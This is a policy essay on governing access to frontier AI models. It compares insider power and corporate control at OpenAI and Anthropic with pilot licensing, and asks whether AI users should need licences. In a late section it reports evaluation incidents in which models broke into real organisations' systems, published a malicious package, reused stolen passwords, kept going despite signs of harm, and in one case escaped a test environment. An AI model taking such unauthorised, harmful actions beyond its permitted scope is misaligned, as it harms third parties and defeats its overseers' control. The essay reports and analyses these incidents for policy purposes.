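The fourth step matters most for rules on access. In 2026 the gap between insiders and everyone else was fairly small, because several companies were competing and the best open-weight models were only months behind, so a would-be dictator inside one company would have faced rivals with similar tools. Davidson and colleagues reply that a company using AI to speed up its own research could turn a short lead into a very large one. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's share filing as making this kind of self-improvement the core of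 its business plan. Anthropic may not achieve this, but the intention gives outsiders a reason to ask who controls the internal models.

Restricting public access can make this problem worse if each new model gives those who have access another head start. Mint warns that if regulators held back several generations of models, the few people with access would gain great power.

In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice (a US law and policy institute), Amos Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. A law that applied only from the day of release would not cover the months of internal use before it. A company could also escape such a law by never releasing its strongest model.

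### Limiting what insiders can do

Internal rules are the simplest remedy. A company can forbid staff from using a model for certain purposes, record every request and train the model to refuse orders that would help someone take power illegally. But the people most able to misuse the model may also be able to change the rules. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and urged Anthropic to restore its earlier commitments to pause development.

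Some outside rules already apply to internal use. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, a guide for developers and regulators, covers three regulatory frameworks that require companies to plan for the risks and report on their safeguards. These reports can alert regulators to problems, but companies write them, and a leader planning serious abuse would be unlikely to disclose it.

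Dividing authority makes abuse harder because an abuser needs more accomplices. A developer could require two executives from different departments to approve any use of a model without safeguards, and give a third person the logs. This works against one reckless person, but less well if everyone involved works for the company and owns shares in it, or if a chief executive can replace anyone who objects.

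Outside evaluators have less of that problem. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress that OpenAI supports, would place them inside the leading companies. But Miranda Bogen, who previously led responsible AI strategy at Meta, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testers can't change what companies do without other tools to back them up. An evaluator who finds that executives have used a model to spy on a journalist needs to be able to tell someone with the power to stop it.

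Evaluators may also come to depend on the companies they check. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, gets early access from OpenAI and Anthropic and receives computing credits from the companies it works with. Hatheway values METR's work but wants a wider network of institutes with their own stable funding. Bogen warns in a co-written paper that industry could capture the process, and that most company proposals concentrate on catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights.

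Wider access would address the cause of the problem, because insiders can't have an exclusive advantage if others have the same model. Publishing the weights would give the widest access, but it would also give criminals the capabilities the restriction was meant to keep from them. Davidson and colleagues propose sharing the strongest systems with several independent parties instead. A legislature's investigators, a court and a public safety institute could each have a version strong enough to check the company and the government. Somebody would still have to choose these parties, and a government intent on abusing its power would try to get its allies chosen.

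### To whom developers answer

OpenAI was a non-profit organisation meant to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, and its board was supposed to put that purpose before profit. In November 2023 the board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The four directors behind the decision gave only a vague explanation, that Altman had not been candid with them, and he was back within days. Landemore and Tasioulas argue in *We need to democratize AI* that the board gave way so easily partly because it lacked legitimacy, meaning the authority to issue binding orders.

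Landemore and Tasioulas think a group as powerful as OpenAI's board owes its employees and the public reasons for what it does, and that citizens' assemblies would represent humanity's interests better than appointed directors. They take no view on whether the board was right to dismiss Altman. The board explained the dismissal poorly, but it might have lost even with excellent reasons, because others controlled the staff and money it needed. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered them jobs.

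OpenAI has since reorganised under an October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Both are elected, so the company answers in part to officials voters can remove. But the agreement may not last. If the structure gets in the way of selling shares to the public, a critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask to change it.

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes in unusual detail who controls the company, under a structure that largely separates voting power from financial ownership.

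| Group | What it can decide | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | Has no general vote on other shareholder matters |
| The seven co-founders | Hold 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, through a single share | Lose that share if fewer than three of them remain in the company holding it for 90 days |
| Other employees | Vote on certain limited matters | Have no vote on ordinary shareholder business through their special shares |
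| Public shareholders | Share the remaining 49.9% of the general vote | Cannot normally change an outcome |

The trust is meant to be independent, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company. They include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive directly but can change the majority of the board. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

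Vacancies can also weaken the trust's influence on the board. In early October, before the share sale, one of the trust's four board seats was empty. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie under the rules described in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The same account says that the trustees elect their own successors and that the agreement governing the trust is not public.

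The power of Anthropic's founders doesn't depend on how much of the company they own. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and they could give away 98% without losing their say over the controlling vote (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to cast that vote, it follows the split among public shareholders.

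An advantage of this arrangement is that shareholders who want more revenue can't vote out the directors for turning away a dangerous customer. On the day trading began, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised not to "bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But the company needs paying customers whoever controls the votes, because it has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with nearly $70 billion due within a year.

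No group in the table represents the people whom a decision about access may harm. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of benefiting humanity. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce that duty, so if Anthropic refused a pharmacy chain access, neither the chain nor its patients could sue to enforce it.

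### The five conditions applied to developers

No accountable body authorised Anthropic or OpenAI to decide who may use their strongest models. US government officials take part in reviewing Anthropic's highest tier, but Congress has not defined their role. Project Glasswing might have met the milder, emergency version of this condition if Anthropic had set a deadline for handing over the decision.

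Both developers are now better at publishing their criteria than Anthropic was when it drew up the first list for Glasswing. They are not as good at giving reasons as they are at publishing criteria. OpenAI, for example, does not explain its identity checks.

Appeals against a developer's decision are weak because the developer judges them itself. The public can't change the rules or remove the people who make them. Customers can switch to another developer and investors can sell their shares, but someone who depends on a hospital that Anthropic has refused to serve has neither option.

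Developers could fix some of these problems themselves. They could explain each refusal in writing and let an independent reviewer overturn it within two weeks, which would be quick enough to matter during a head start. But they can't authorise themselves on the public's behalf, and a promise to obey the public is worth little if the company can withdraw it. Public authorisation and a binding promise both require a law.

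## What a professional licence does: the example of pilots

A law could let developers sell their models but not choose who uses them, for instance by requiring a professional licence for access to the most dangerous versions. The usual example is the airline pilot, who can kill hundreds of people with one mistake and whose passengers cannot check the pilot's skill. But the licence accounts for only part of aviation's safety, and the evidence for the best-known American rule about pilots' experience is weak.

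### Registration, certification and licences

Registration puts a person's name on an official list so that a regulator knows whom to look for after a complaint, but anyone who fills in the form may do the work. With voluntary certification, an organisation confirms that someone has passed its tests. Customers can insist on a certified personal trainer or save money by hiring one without a certificate. Licensing removes that choice by making it illegal to practise without a licence.

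Preventing customers from hiring an unlicensed pilot is easier to justify when a bad choice would hurt other people, such as those living under a flight path. A permit for dangerous materials, such as explosives, also protects outsiders, but it controls who may hold the materials and depends mainly on background checks and secure premises.

The word "certificate" can mean a licence or a voluntary qualification. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying in the United States, gives pilots certificates that are licences, since flying without one is generally illegal. The certificates that Anthropic accepts from security testers as evidence of skill are voluntary.

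### How a pilot qualifies

In the government's online edition of the US federal aviation regulations, eCFR's *§ 61.5 Certificates and ratings issued under this part* (2026) lists six pilot certificates under Part 61, from student to airline transport. GAO's *Aviation Workforce* (2026), a report by the audit office of Congress, explains what the main ones allow. A private pilot may carry passengers but not for pay, and a commercial pilot may fly for pay. Both the captain and the first officer of an airline flight need an airline transport certificate. Anybody who meets the published requirements can get a higher certificate, whether or not they work for an approved company.

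eCFR's *Part 61—Certification* (2026) defines the tests, and SlashGear's *What Is The 1500-Hour Rule For Pilots?* describes the duties that continue after a pilot qualifies. A pilot also needs a type rating for certain aircraft, including airliners, and eCFR's *§ 61.157 Flight proficiency* provides for a practical test to get one.

| Part of the licence | What the pilot must do | What it guards against |
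|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | Answer questions on paper or a computer | Ignorance of the rules, the weather or the aircraft |
| Practical test | Answer an examiner's questions and demonstrate manoeuvres | Knowing the theory but being unable to fly |
| Logged hours | Fly 1,500 hours for the full airline certificate, including 500 cross-country and 100 at night | Meeting difficult conditions for the first time with passengers aboard |
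| Medical certificate | Pass regular examinations | Illness in flight |
| Type rating | Pass a test for a particular type of aircraft | Habits from one aircraft that are dangerous in another |
| Recurrent checks | Train in a simulator and make at least three take-offs and landings every 90 days | Skills that fade |
| Suspension or revocation | Stop flying | Further harm from a pilot who is unfit or has broken the rules |

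The requirements for a pilot's licence make up for each other's weaknesses. A practical test lasts a few hours, so an examiner can't see how the candidate handles icing at the end of a long night. Logged hours are supposed to fill that gap, but they don't show how well the candidate flew.

Regulators can also add requirements for a particular aircraft model. Anyone who wants to fly a Robinson R-22 helicopter must first have ground training on its particular dangers, such as mast bumping, in which the rotor hub strikes the shaft that holds it up. To command the helicopter, a pilot needs 200 hours in helicopters, including at least 50 in the R-22. A pilot with less experience can substitute ten hours of training in the R-22 and an instructor's statement that they are proficient, but must then pass a review within a year to keep flying it.

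A pilot may not fly on a suspended, revoked or expired certificate. If the FAA suspends or revokes a certificate, the pilot can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an agency independent of the FAA, and then to a federal court. In an emergency the FAA can ground the pilot immediately, and the NTSB must then decide the appeal within 60 days. When an AI developer suspends a customer, any appeal goes to the developer itself rather than to an independent body.

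Pilot licensing also meets the other conditions for a legitimate gatekeeper better than AI developers do. Congress gave the FAA its authority and can change the rules, and the FAA publishes those rules with its reasons. However, the FAA has little say over what people use aircraft for. It can stop a private pilot from charging for a flight, but it doesn't decide which journeys are worth making.

### The system around the pilot

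Licensed pilots fly aircraft whose designs the FAA has approved, and air traffic controllers keep the aircraft apart. The pilots' employers have duties too, and when something goes wrong, independent investigators try to find out why. The crash of a Colgan Air flight near Buffalo, New York, on 12 February 2009 involved every part of this system.

Controllers had guided the flight down to 2,300 feet, and the crew had noticed a lot of ice on the plane. As it slowed for landing, the controls began to shake, a warning that the wings were about to lose lift. The captain pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. An automatic device pushed the controls forward three times, but the plane kept falling and hit a house 27 seconds after the first warning. The crash killed all 49 people aboard and one person on the ground.

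The NTSB found that the captain's response to the warning had caused the crash. It also criticised both pilots for failing to watch their airspeed and for chatting during the approach, when federal rules allow only necessary conversation. It blamed Colgan for inadequate procedures for choosing airspeeds in icy conditions. According to slides by an NTSB member, airline training had not fully prepared the crew for an unexpected stall.

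Both pilots were probably tired. The captain had spent a recent night in the airline's crew room, and the first officer had travelled overnight from Seattle on two cargo flights. She said on the cockpit recording that she had earned $15,800 the year before. The captain had failed four flight tests for certificates or ratings before passing each on a later attempt, and had left two of the failures off his job application.

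A licence could not have fixed most of this. Colgan wrote the airspeed procedures, and a rested crew might have noticed the falling speed. The NTSB's *Colgan Findings* (2022) recommend specific leadership training for first officers who become captains. Recommendations like this let other crews learn from a crash, but they depend on flight recorders and investigators with access to the evidence.

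### The 1,500-hour rule

In 2010 Congress responded to the crash with a law that included a much stricter experience requirement for first officers. Airlines had been able to hire first officers with a commercial certificate, which takes about 250 flight hours. From August 2013 first officers needed an airline transport certificate, as captains already did, which takes 1,500 hours. The FAA allowed 750 hours for military pilots and 1,000 or 1,250 for graduates of approved aviation courses.

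On the night of the crash, the Colgan captain had 3,379 hours and the first officer 2,244, both well over 1,500. The rule would have mattered more when Colgan hired them. The captain reported only 618 hours on his 2005 application, so he would have needed hundreds more to join. The Air Current suggests that the cockpit recording helps explain the focus on hours. When the captain mentioned how few he'd had when he was starting out, the first officer replied, "that's not much".

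The first officer had 1,470 hours when she joined, so the rule would have required only 30 more. She had flown mostly around Phoenix, Arizona, with six hours in real instrument conditions, such as cloud. Minutes before the crash, she told the captain she had never seen icing conditions before joining Colgan. Another 30 hours of flying around Phoenix would not have changed that. A commentary in AIN (2026), an aviation news outlet, also notes that logged hours are not all equal.

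The FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013) estimated that requiring the higher certificate would cost about $6.4 billion over 20 years, before subtracting the savings from the shorter routes. It listed "No Identifiable Accident Benefits" next to that figure. The FAA's accident investigators had examined crashes involving first officers with under 1,500 hours and found other causes, which better training would address. The FAA had earlier calculated that even if the hours requirement were credited with preventing all of those crashes, the benefit would be only $23 million.

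The same rule included a new course in airline flying and a type rating for first officers. The FAA expected these to cost $313 million and produce $577 million in safety benefits. The expected benefits of training aimed at known causes of accidents therefore exceeded its costs, which was not true of the hours requirement.

However, the FAA's evidence gives some support for requiring experience. Its investigators reviewed 31 airline accidents and judged that the whole package of changes would have been highly effective against three of them. In all three, neither pilot met the new minimum for their job, and the investigators concluded that more experience would have affected the outcome. For captains, the new minimum was 1,000 hours of airline flying or similar work, which is much closer to the job than circling a local airfield.

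*Pilot Source Study 2015* (Smith, Smith and colleagues, 2017) compared the training records of pilots whom regional airlines hired before and after the change. Average experience at hiring rose from 1,597 hours to 3,071, but the share of pilots who completed their airline training fell from 93% to 84%, and the average number of extra training sessions per pilot rose from 0.52 to 1.20. Smith and colleagues think long gaps between flight school and the airline wore away the benefits of good early training.

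Other explanations are possible. The earlier data came from a handful of airlines that agreed to take part, while the later data covered 19. Airlines were also struggling to find pilots after the change, so they may have accepted weaker candidates. Pilots with fewer than 1,500 hours did best under the new rule, but airlines could hire them only if they came from the military or an approved aviation course, so their success may reflect that schooling. The study also measured success in training, not accidents, and major airlines paid for part of it. It is good evidence that total hours do not reliably predict who will do well in training, but weaker evidence about safety.

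SlashGear credits the latest regulations with a dramatic fall in US aviation deaths. In *Strong Pilot Training Standards Keep Our Skies Safe*, the pilots' union ALPA also cites the country's safety record to defend the hours requirement. But the 2010 law also changed training, so we can't tell from the record how much the hours requirement contributed.

### Effects on the supply of pilots

The rule made the path to an airline job longer and more expensive. *Competitive Impact of the 1,500-Hour Rule on U.S. Airlines* (Markiewicz, 2026), a student paper, compared American airlines with Canadian and Mexican ones on cross-border routes from 2012 to 2014. After the rule, American regional airlines cut the seats they offered by 19% relative to their foreign counterparts, while the large American airlines added 34%. The foreign airlines are a sensible comparison because the rule didn't apply to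 them. But American Airlines and US Airways merged during the same period, which may also have affected how many seats were offered.

The pandemic then made the rule's effect harder to isolate. Airlines offered pilots early retirement in 2020, and when passengers returned, the large airlines hired pilots from the regional ones. One large airline told GAO that it had to withdraw regional flights from 29 airports in 2022. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *GAO Catalogs Aviation Workforce Woes*, two regional airlines partly blamed the hours requirement for the pilot shortage, while the union blamed the airlines' own staff cuts. Regional airlines then raised average starting pay for first officers from about $52 an hour in 2021 to $93 in 2024, and the supply of pilots recovered without a change to the rule.

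In 2022 the regional airline Republic asked the FAA to let graduates of its own academy start at 750 hours, as military pilots can. AirlineGeeks' *The 1,500-Hour Rule Explained* (2025) reports that the FAA refused because Republic had not shown that its training was equivalent to military experience. The law places the burden of proof on anyone who wants fewer hours. The FAA may accept courses in place of hours only if the courses would improve safety more than the hours would, although nobody had to show that 1,500 hours was the right number.

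Some European pilots qualify with fewer flight hours, through a licence that assesses how well they fly in a two-pilot cockpit. The FAA considered this type of licence in 2013 but thought there was too little data on how pilots who trained for it performed. In 2024 Congress ordered the FAA to set requirements for a standard course that airlines could teach to candidates for the reduced-hours certificate. The deadline was November 2024, but GAO found that the FAA had still not issued the requirements by February 2026.

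### What licensing does in other occupations

Some of the best evidence that licensing can save lives comes from midwifery. American states and cities began to require midwives to have licences at different times between 1900 and 1940. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) used these differences in timing to separate the effect of the laws from general improvements in medicine. They found that licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7–8% and may have slightly reduced infant deaths.

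The average result across occupations is less favourable. Kleiner and Soltas (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, studied jobs that some states license and others don't. They found that licensing raised wages and working hours but reduced the number of people employed. On average, it reduced the total value that workers and customers got from the occupation by 12%, and workers bore 70% of the loss. Customers valued the improvement in quality at about 80% of the increase in price, and higher wages covered about 60% of what workers spent on the required training.

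Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, studied a website where people hire plumbers, electricians and other home-improvement workers. According to JLC's *Research*, their data covered more than a million requests from 2015. Workers' verified licences appeared on the site at varying times, so the researchers could test whether customers responded to them. Customers responded much more to reviews and prices than to licences. States with stricter licensing rules had less competition and higher prices, but their customers were no more satisfied.

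These results differ partly because the studies measured different things. A customer can usually tell whether a bathroom looks good and rate the plumber, but a mother who chose an incompetent midwife in 1910 might have died before she could warn anyone. Satisfaction scores can also miss dangers such as bad wiring, which may not start a fire until years after the review.

The studies also compared different policies. Anderson and colleagues examined the introduction of licensing, while Farronato and colleagues compared states with stricter and looser rules. A basic test may remove the most dangerous practitioners, but each further requirement may raise costs more than it improves safety. The Minneapolis Fed's *The negative value of a job license* explains that little can be learned from Kleiner and Soltas's method about jobs that every state licenses, such as medicine and law. Flying is similar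 because one federal system covers the whole country.

A licence can increase access if the law previously banned the work. Kiser examined births from 1989 to 2021 in states that began to license midwives who were not nurses. Home births rose by 20–30%, with little evidence of an effect on the health of mothers or babies. These laws gave parents another legal choice, whereas the earlier laws had restricted people who were already practising.

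Passengers can't judge a pilot's skill and may not survive a mistake, as was true of expectant mothers and their midwives in 1910. This is a strong argument for requiring some proof of competence, but it doesn't help a regulator choose between 750 and 1,500 flight hours.

### How incumbents keep rivals out

People who already hold a licence benefit when it is hard to get, because having fewer competitors raises their pay. They also know the work best, so governments often ask them to write the exams and sit on the licensing board. They can then add requirements that apply only to newcomers, or persuade the government that cheaper rivals need the same licence to do their work.

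North Carolina's dental board, made up mostly of practising dentists, told shops offering cheap teeth whitening to stop, saying they were practising dentistry without a licence. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the US Supreme Court ruled that a board controlled by the people it regulates is exempt from competition law only if the state actively supervises it.

Doctors also competed with midwives. Adams writes in *Occupational licensing of a credence good* that physicians nearly drove midwives out of existence in the early 20th century, and midwives attended only 0.9% of American births in 1975. Yet Anderson and colleagues found that requiring midwives to hold licences saved lives early in the century. A rule can protect both the public and an established profession, so evidence that the profession gained from it doesn't prove it was useless.

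Critics suspect something similar of the 1,500-hour rule. *How The 1,500 Hour Rule To Become A Commercial Pilot Compromises Safety*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, argues that the pilots' union had wanted the rule for years because a shortage of pilots drives up wages. The union denies any conflict with safety. Perkinson (2026), in *How the 1,500-Hour Rule Transformed Airline Safety*, counts the rule among campaigns that made flying safer and improved union members' working lives.

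But many pilots already in the job had to meet the new standard too. American Eagle, a regional airline, asked the FAA to exempt serving first officers who had 1,000 hours in their type of aircraft, and the FAA replied that Congress had given it no discretion to do so. Relatives of the people who died on the Colgan flight also supported the rule, and they had no stake in pilots' pay.

The airlines have the opposite interest, since more applicants would make pilots cheaper to hire. Roll Call's *FAA nominee Bedford defends pilot training rule position* (2025) reports that Bryan Bedford, the long-time head of Republic and nominee to run the FAA, would not promise senators to keep the rule. The FAA under Bedford might relax a requirement that his old company had tried to escape.

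An expiry date would make it harder for either side to keep a rule that the evidence doesn't support. The special requirements for Robinson helicopters lapse on 22 August 2029 unless the FAA acts first. The 1,500-hour rule has no expiry date, and in 2013 the FAA said only that it would consider a formal review as better data on flight hours and training became available.

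## Would a licence for AI users work?

Aviation regulators approve aircraft designs and also license the people who fly them. Most proposals to license AI cover only the system, by requiring companies to get permission before they build or host a powerful one. Licensing users would mean testing the people who give the system instructions, and there are far more of them than developers.

### Licences for developers

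In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. Microsoft, OpenAI's close partner, supported the idea later that month. Kahn (2023), in *Microsoft*, reported that the company also wanted licences for the data centres that train and run powerful models. Developers would have had to identify their customers, as banks must to prevent money laundering, but nobody would have tested those customers.

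Before the Senate hearing, Stanford Law School's *Licensing Powerful and Complex AI* had already suggested licences to develop and operate AI applications. It said the need for a licence would grow with the application's power and complexity. According to the paper, a hospital would not dare to use a cancer-diagnosis system without a licence, because of the liability.

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes three kinds of licence. A developer would need a training licence for any model that takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. A data centre would need a compute licence if it could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second. At that speed, 10²⁵ operations would take about three years, so the rule would cover many sites too small to train a leading model quickly. Companies that build products on a licensed model would need an application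 licence and would have to declare each product's intended purposes and sectors. This would give the regulator some control over how models are used, but people who use the finished products would still not need a licence.

A former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which issues and oversees more than three million radio licences, argued against licensing AI in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). Broadcasters got their licences on conditions meant to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices. The industry gradually had those conditions weakened or removed, and the licences came to protect the companies that held them. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* similarly argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can afford the cost of government approval more easily than a start-up can.

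The former chairman also compared open-weight models to pirate radio. The FCC once shut down a station that consisted of a laptop and a cheap transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Anyone can similarly run a free model, whatever licences the large developers hold. Instead of licences, he proposed a new agency that would set standards for the effects of AI and apply them to everybody. But those standards would also be hard to enforce against people running models on private computers, because there is no broadcast signal for an inspector to trace.

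Another suggestion is to license the engineers who build AI, as states license doctors, so that they could put public safety ahead of an employer's orders. Schneier (2024), in *Licensing AI Engineers*, saw the idea's appeal but doubted it was feasible. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) warns that any American licence for AI models could face lawsuits over free speech, the Fourteenth Amendment and the limits of federal agencies' powers. A licence for users might be even more open to a free-speech lawsuit, since people use these models to write and to look things up.

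Congress did not adopt Altman's plan, but by 2026 the Center for American Progress, a think tank, was calling the federal government's dealings with developers "de facto licensing".

### The AI driver's licence

When OpenAI's GPT-4o was among the strongest models, joshua w proposed on the internet forum LessWrong that people should need an "AI driver's licence" to use advanced AI systems. Companies that offer such systems would have to check that their customers had one or face penalties.

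An applicant would show identification, take an online course in the technical and ethical sides of using AI, and pass a test. The process would take five to 12 hours and cost little. An international body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), would set the requirements. Independent organisations would run the courses and issue the licences, and governments would audit them. The licence would have a single class, require no background check and normally last for life.

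The proposed licence for AI users is much less demanding than a British driving licence, which, according to the proposal, takes three to six months to get and costs about $2,000. A better comparison is the research-ethics certificate that some universities require before they let scientists use patient data, which takes about five hours to earn but still expires after five years.

Even a short course is a large burden when everybody has to take it. If 1.2 billion people each spent five to 12 hours on it, the total would be 6 billion to 14.4 billion hours. At 2,000 hours a year, that is a year of full-time work for three to seven million people.

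Under the proposal, competition between issuers is supposed to make licences cheap and convenient. It may also make the tests easy to pass, because an issuer that fails a lot of candidates will lose business to one that doesn't. Government auditors would have to catch this, and they would need their own evidence of what a competent user can do.

The licence's scope is also a problem. The proposal is meant for systems that could seriously threaten society, but it borrows its definition of them from the "high-risk" category in the European Union's AI Act. That category depends largely on what a system is for and includes software for sorting job applications. A recruiter might therefore need a licence, while somebody using a general model to look for flaws in a bank's software might not.

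The proposal's strangest omission is background checks, which it leaves out because they would add cost and delay and the public would be less likely to accept them. Yet it cites research linking background checks for gun buyers in the United States to a 15% fall in homicides. It also justifies having a single class of licence by citing a finding that gun laws work best when they control who may have a gun rather than which kinds. Both findings support checking people more than they support giving them a course.

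One reader objected that a licensing committee under pressure from interest groups might test whether applicants follow its preferred rules instead of whether they are competent, and that companies might use the licence to keep out competitors. North Carolina's dentists did something similar when they told shops to stop whitening teeth. The reader also made a weaker objection, that a licence rests on force because the state will punish people who ignore it, and that this alone was reason enough to reject it. The same argument would rule out driving licences, which few people want to abolish.

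The reader also didn't want China and Russia voting on which software Americans may use. Both countries belong to ISO, but its standards bind nobody until a government writes them into law, so an American legislature could change or reject the requirements.

### Mistakes and deliberate misuse

Pilots hardly ever want to crash, so better training protects nearly everyone. Some of the harm people do with AI is also accidental. Training would help a lawyer who files a court document with citations that a model made up, or an employee who gives an AI agent access to customer records and finds that it has deleted them.

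*Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that hospitals, financial firms or police forces might have to complete a course or obtain a licence before they use high-risk AI. Regulators would then deal with thousands of organisations instead of a billion individuals. Individuals already have duties that don't depend on the tool they use. A lawyer, for example, must check a citation whether it came from a legal database or a chatbot.

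The argument for restricting access to the strongest models is mainly about deliberate harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in fields including hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud and biology. People who commit fraud already know it is wrong, and a course in using AI well might make them more effective at it.

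A licence might deter some criminals by linking their names to their accounts, which would make them easier to find. An identity check would do the same without requiring users to take a course. Neither would stop a criminal who uses somebody else's licence or downloads a model.

### What an examiner could test

Skill in using AI goes out of date much faster than skill in flying a plane, where the way to recover from a stall has hardly changed since the early days of aviation. Between June and November 2026, Anthropic released versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of its most capable models. Someone who passed a test in June would have learned the behaviour and weaknesses of a model that Anthropic had replaced twice by the end of the year. Under the driver's licence proposal, they would normally never have to take another test.

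Self-driving cars had a similar problem, as there was no agreed standard for what a test driver needed to know. IEEE Spectrum's *Will You Need a New License to Operate a Self-Driving Car?* reported that Google made its test drivers complete weeks of lessons and rigorous exams, while Audi's entire programme for similar work took a couple of hours.

Some skills last longer because they apply to any model. Users should know how to check an answer against an independent source and how to limit the files and accounts that an AI agent can reach. Exams in specialised fields could cover more. Security testers, who have had professional exams for years, must get the owner's permission and agree which machines they may touch. Biologists have established rules for handling dangerous organisms. An examiner could test either group on the rules of their own profession, with a shorter paper on the model.

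### Which use would need a licence

Users of advanced AI systems are harder to identify than pilots because models are built into search engines, word processors and phones. If every use needed a licence, people would have to take a licensing course before asking for a recipe. If only dangerous requests needed one, software would have to recognise them, which is difficult because a criminal exploiting a security flaw and the person repairing it can make the same request.

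The law would also have to decide who counts as the user. An accountant may use a program that sends requests to a model without the accountant knowing. One company's account may carry requests from thousands of employees and from other programs.

The companies that host models could enforce a licence if the law answered these questions. As Ansari explains, they can already grant or revoke access for an organisation, a project or a single key, the password a program uses to reach a model. OpenAI places its ordinary business customers in usage tiers based on how much they have paid, from $5 for the lowest paid tier to $1,000 for the highest. A host could check a licence number in much the same way.

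The boundary is clearest for reduced refusals, because the host has to switch that setting on for a particular user. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposed such an arrangement for security researchers before Anthropic and OpenAI opened their vetting schemes. It suggested that governments protect developers who followed an approved scheme from liability, since developers might otherwise hesitate to give anyone such access. A licence for this setting would not affect ordinary users.

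### Whether the operator controls the machine

A pilot's licence makes passengers safer because a trained pilot can normally make the aircraft do what they intend. In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes these incidents, and the company later found a fourth from January.

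In each test, the model had to find a piece of secret information by breaking into another computer on a practice network. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it in the roughly one hour it was available. The model then used a password taken from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

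The people running these tests would have passed any plausible licensing exam. They worked for a leading AI developer and for Irregular, a company that specialises in such tests. But the runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and nobody intervened between the model's actions. The earliest of the first three cases dated from April, but Anthropic found it only in late July, when it searched its records after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. The first two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything either.

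Anthropic first explained this as mostly an operational failure, because the models had believed that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. In September, after a closer investigation, it concluded that the models had also misread the evidence in ways that let them carry on, and had pursued the task recklessly. When investigators replayed the Mythos 5 case with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model more readily acknowledged that it might do harm, but it mostly kept going and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

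An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When investigators added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. In a recreation of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the later Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. The newer models correctly said each time that they were in a simulation, so these figures may not predict what they would do on the real internet. Even so, the same operator instructions produced very different results because Anthropic had trained the models differently.

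Better operators could still have prevented the four incidents. Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular should have checked the connections before the tests and watched the records during them, and that the instructions should have stated which systems were out of bounds. A licensing course could teach all of this, but that training might not have been enough in two other cases that summer. OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access when the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

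Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack anything. The models in its tests also ran without the usual safeguards, and the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth. So for most users, the developer's safeguards matter more than the user's training. The users who most resemble Anthropic's testers are professionals who are given models that refuse less, so that they can attack systems with permission. They have the best reason to learn how to contain and supervise a model.

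A licence meant to guarantee control would have to apply to a specific model, much as a pilot's type rating applies to a specific type of aircraft. A new version would require a new check of both the model and the user.

### Skill without good intentions: Germanwings, 2015

On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf waited until the captain had left the cockpit, then set the autopilot to descend. He kept the door locked while the crew tried to get in. About ten minutes later the plane hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard.

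The French air accident investigation agency, BEA (2016), found that the co-pilot's instructors and examiners had judged his professional level to be above standard. He had passed the airline's proficiency check five months before the crash. Investigators interviewed pilots and instructors who had flown with him in the months before the crash, and none reported any concern about his behaviour.

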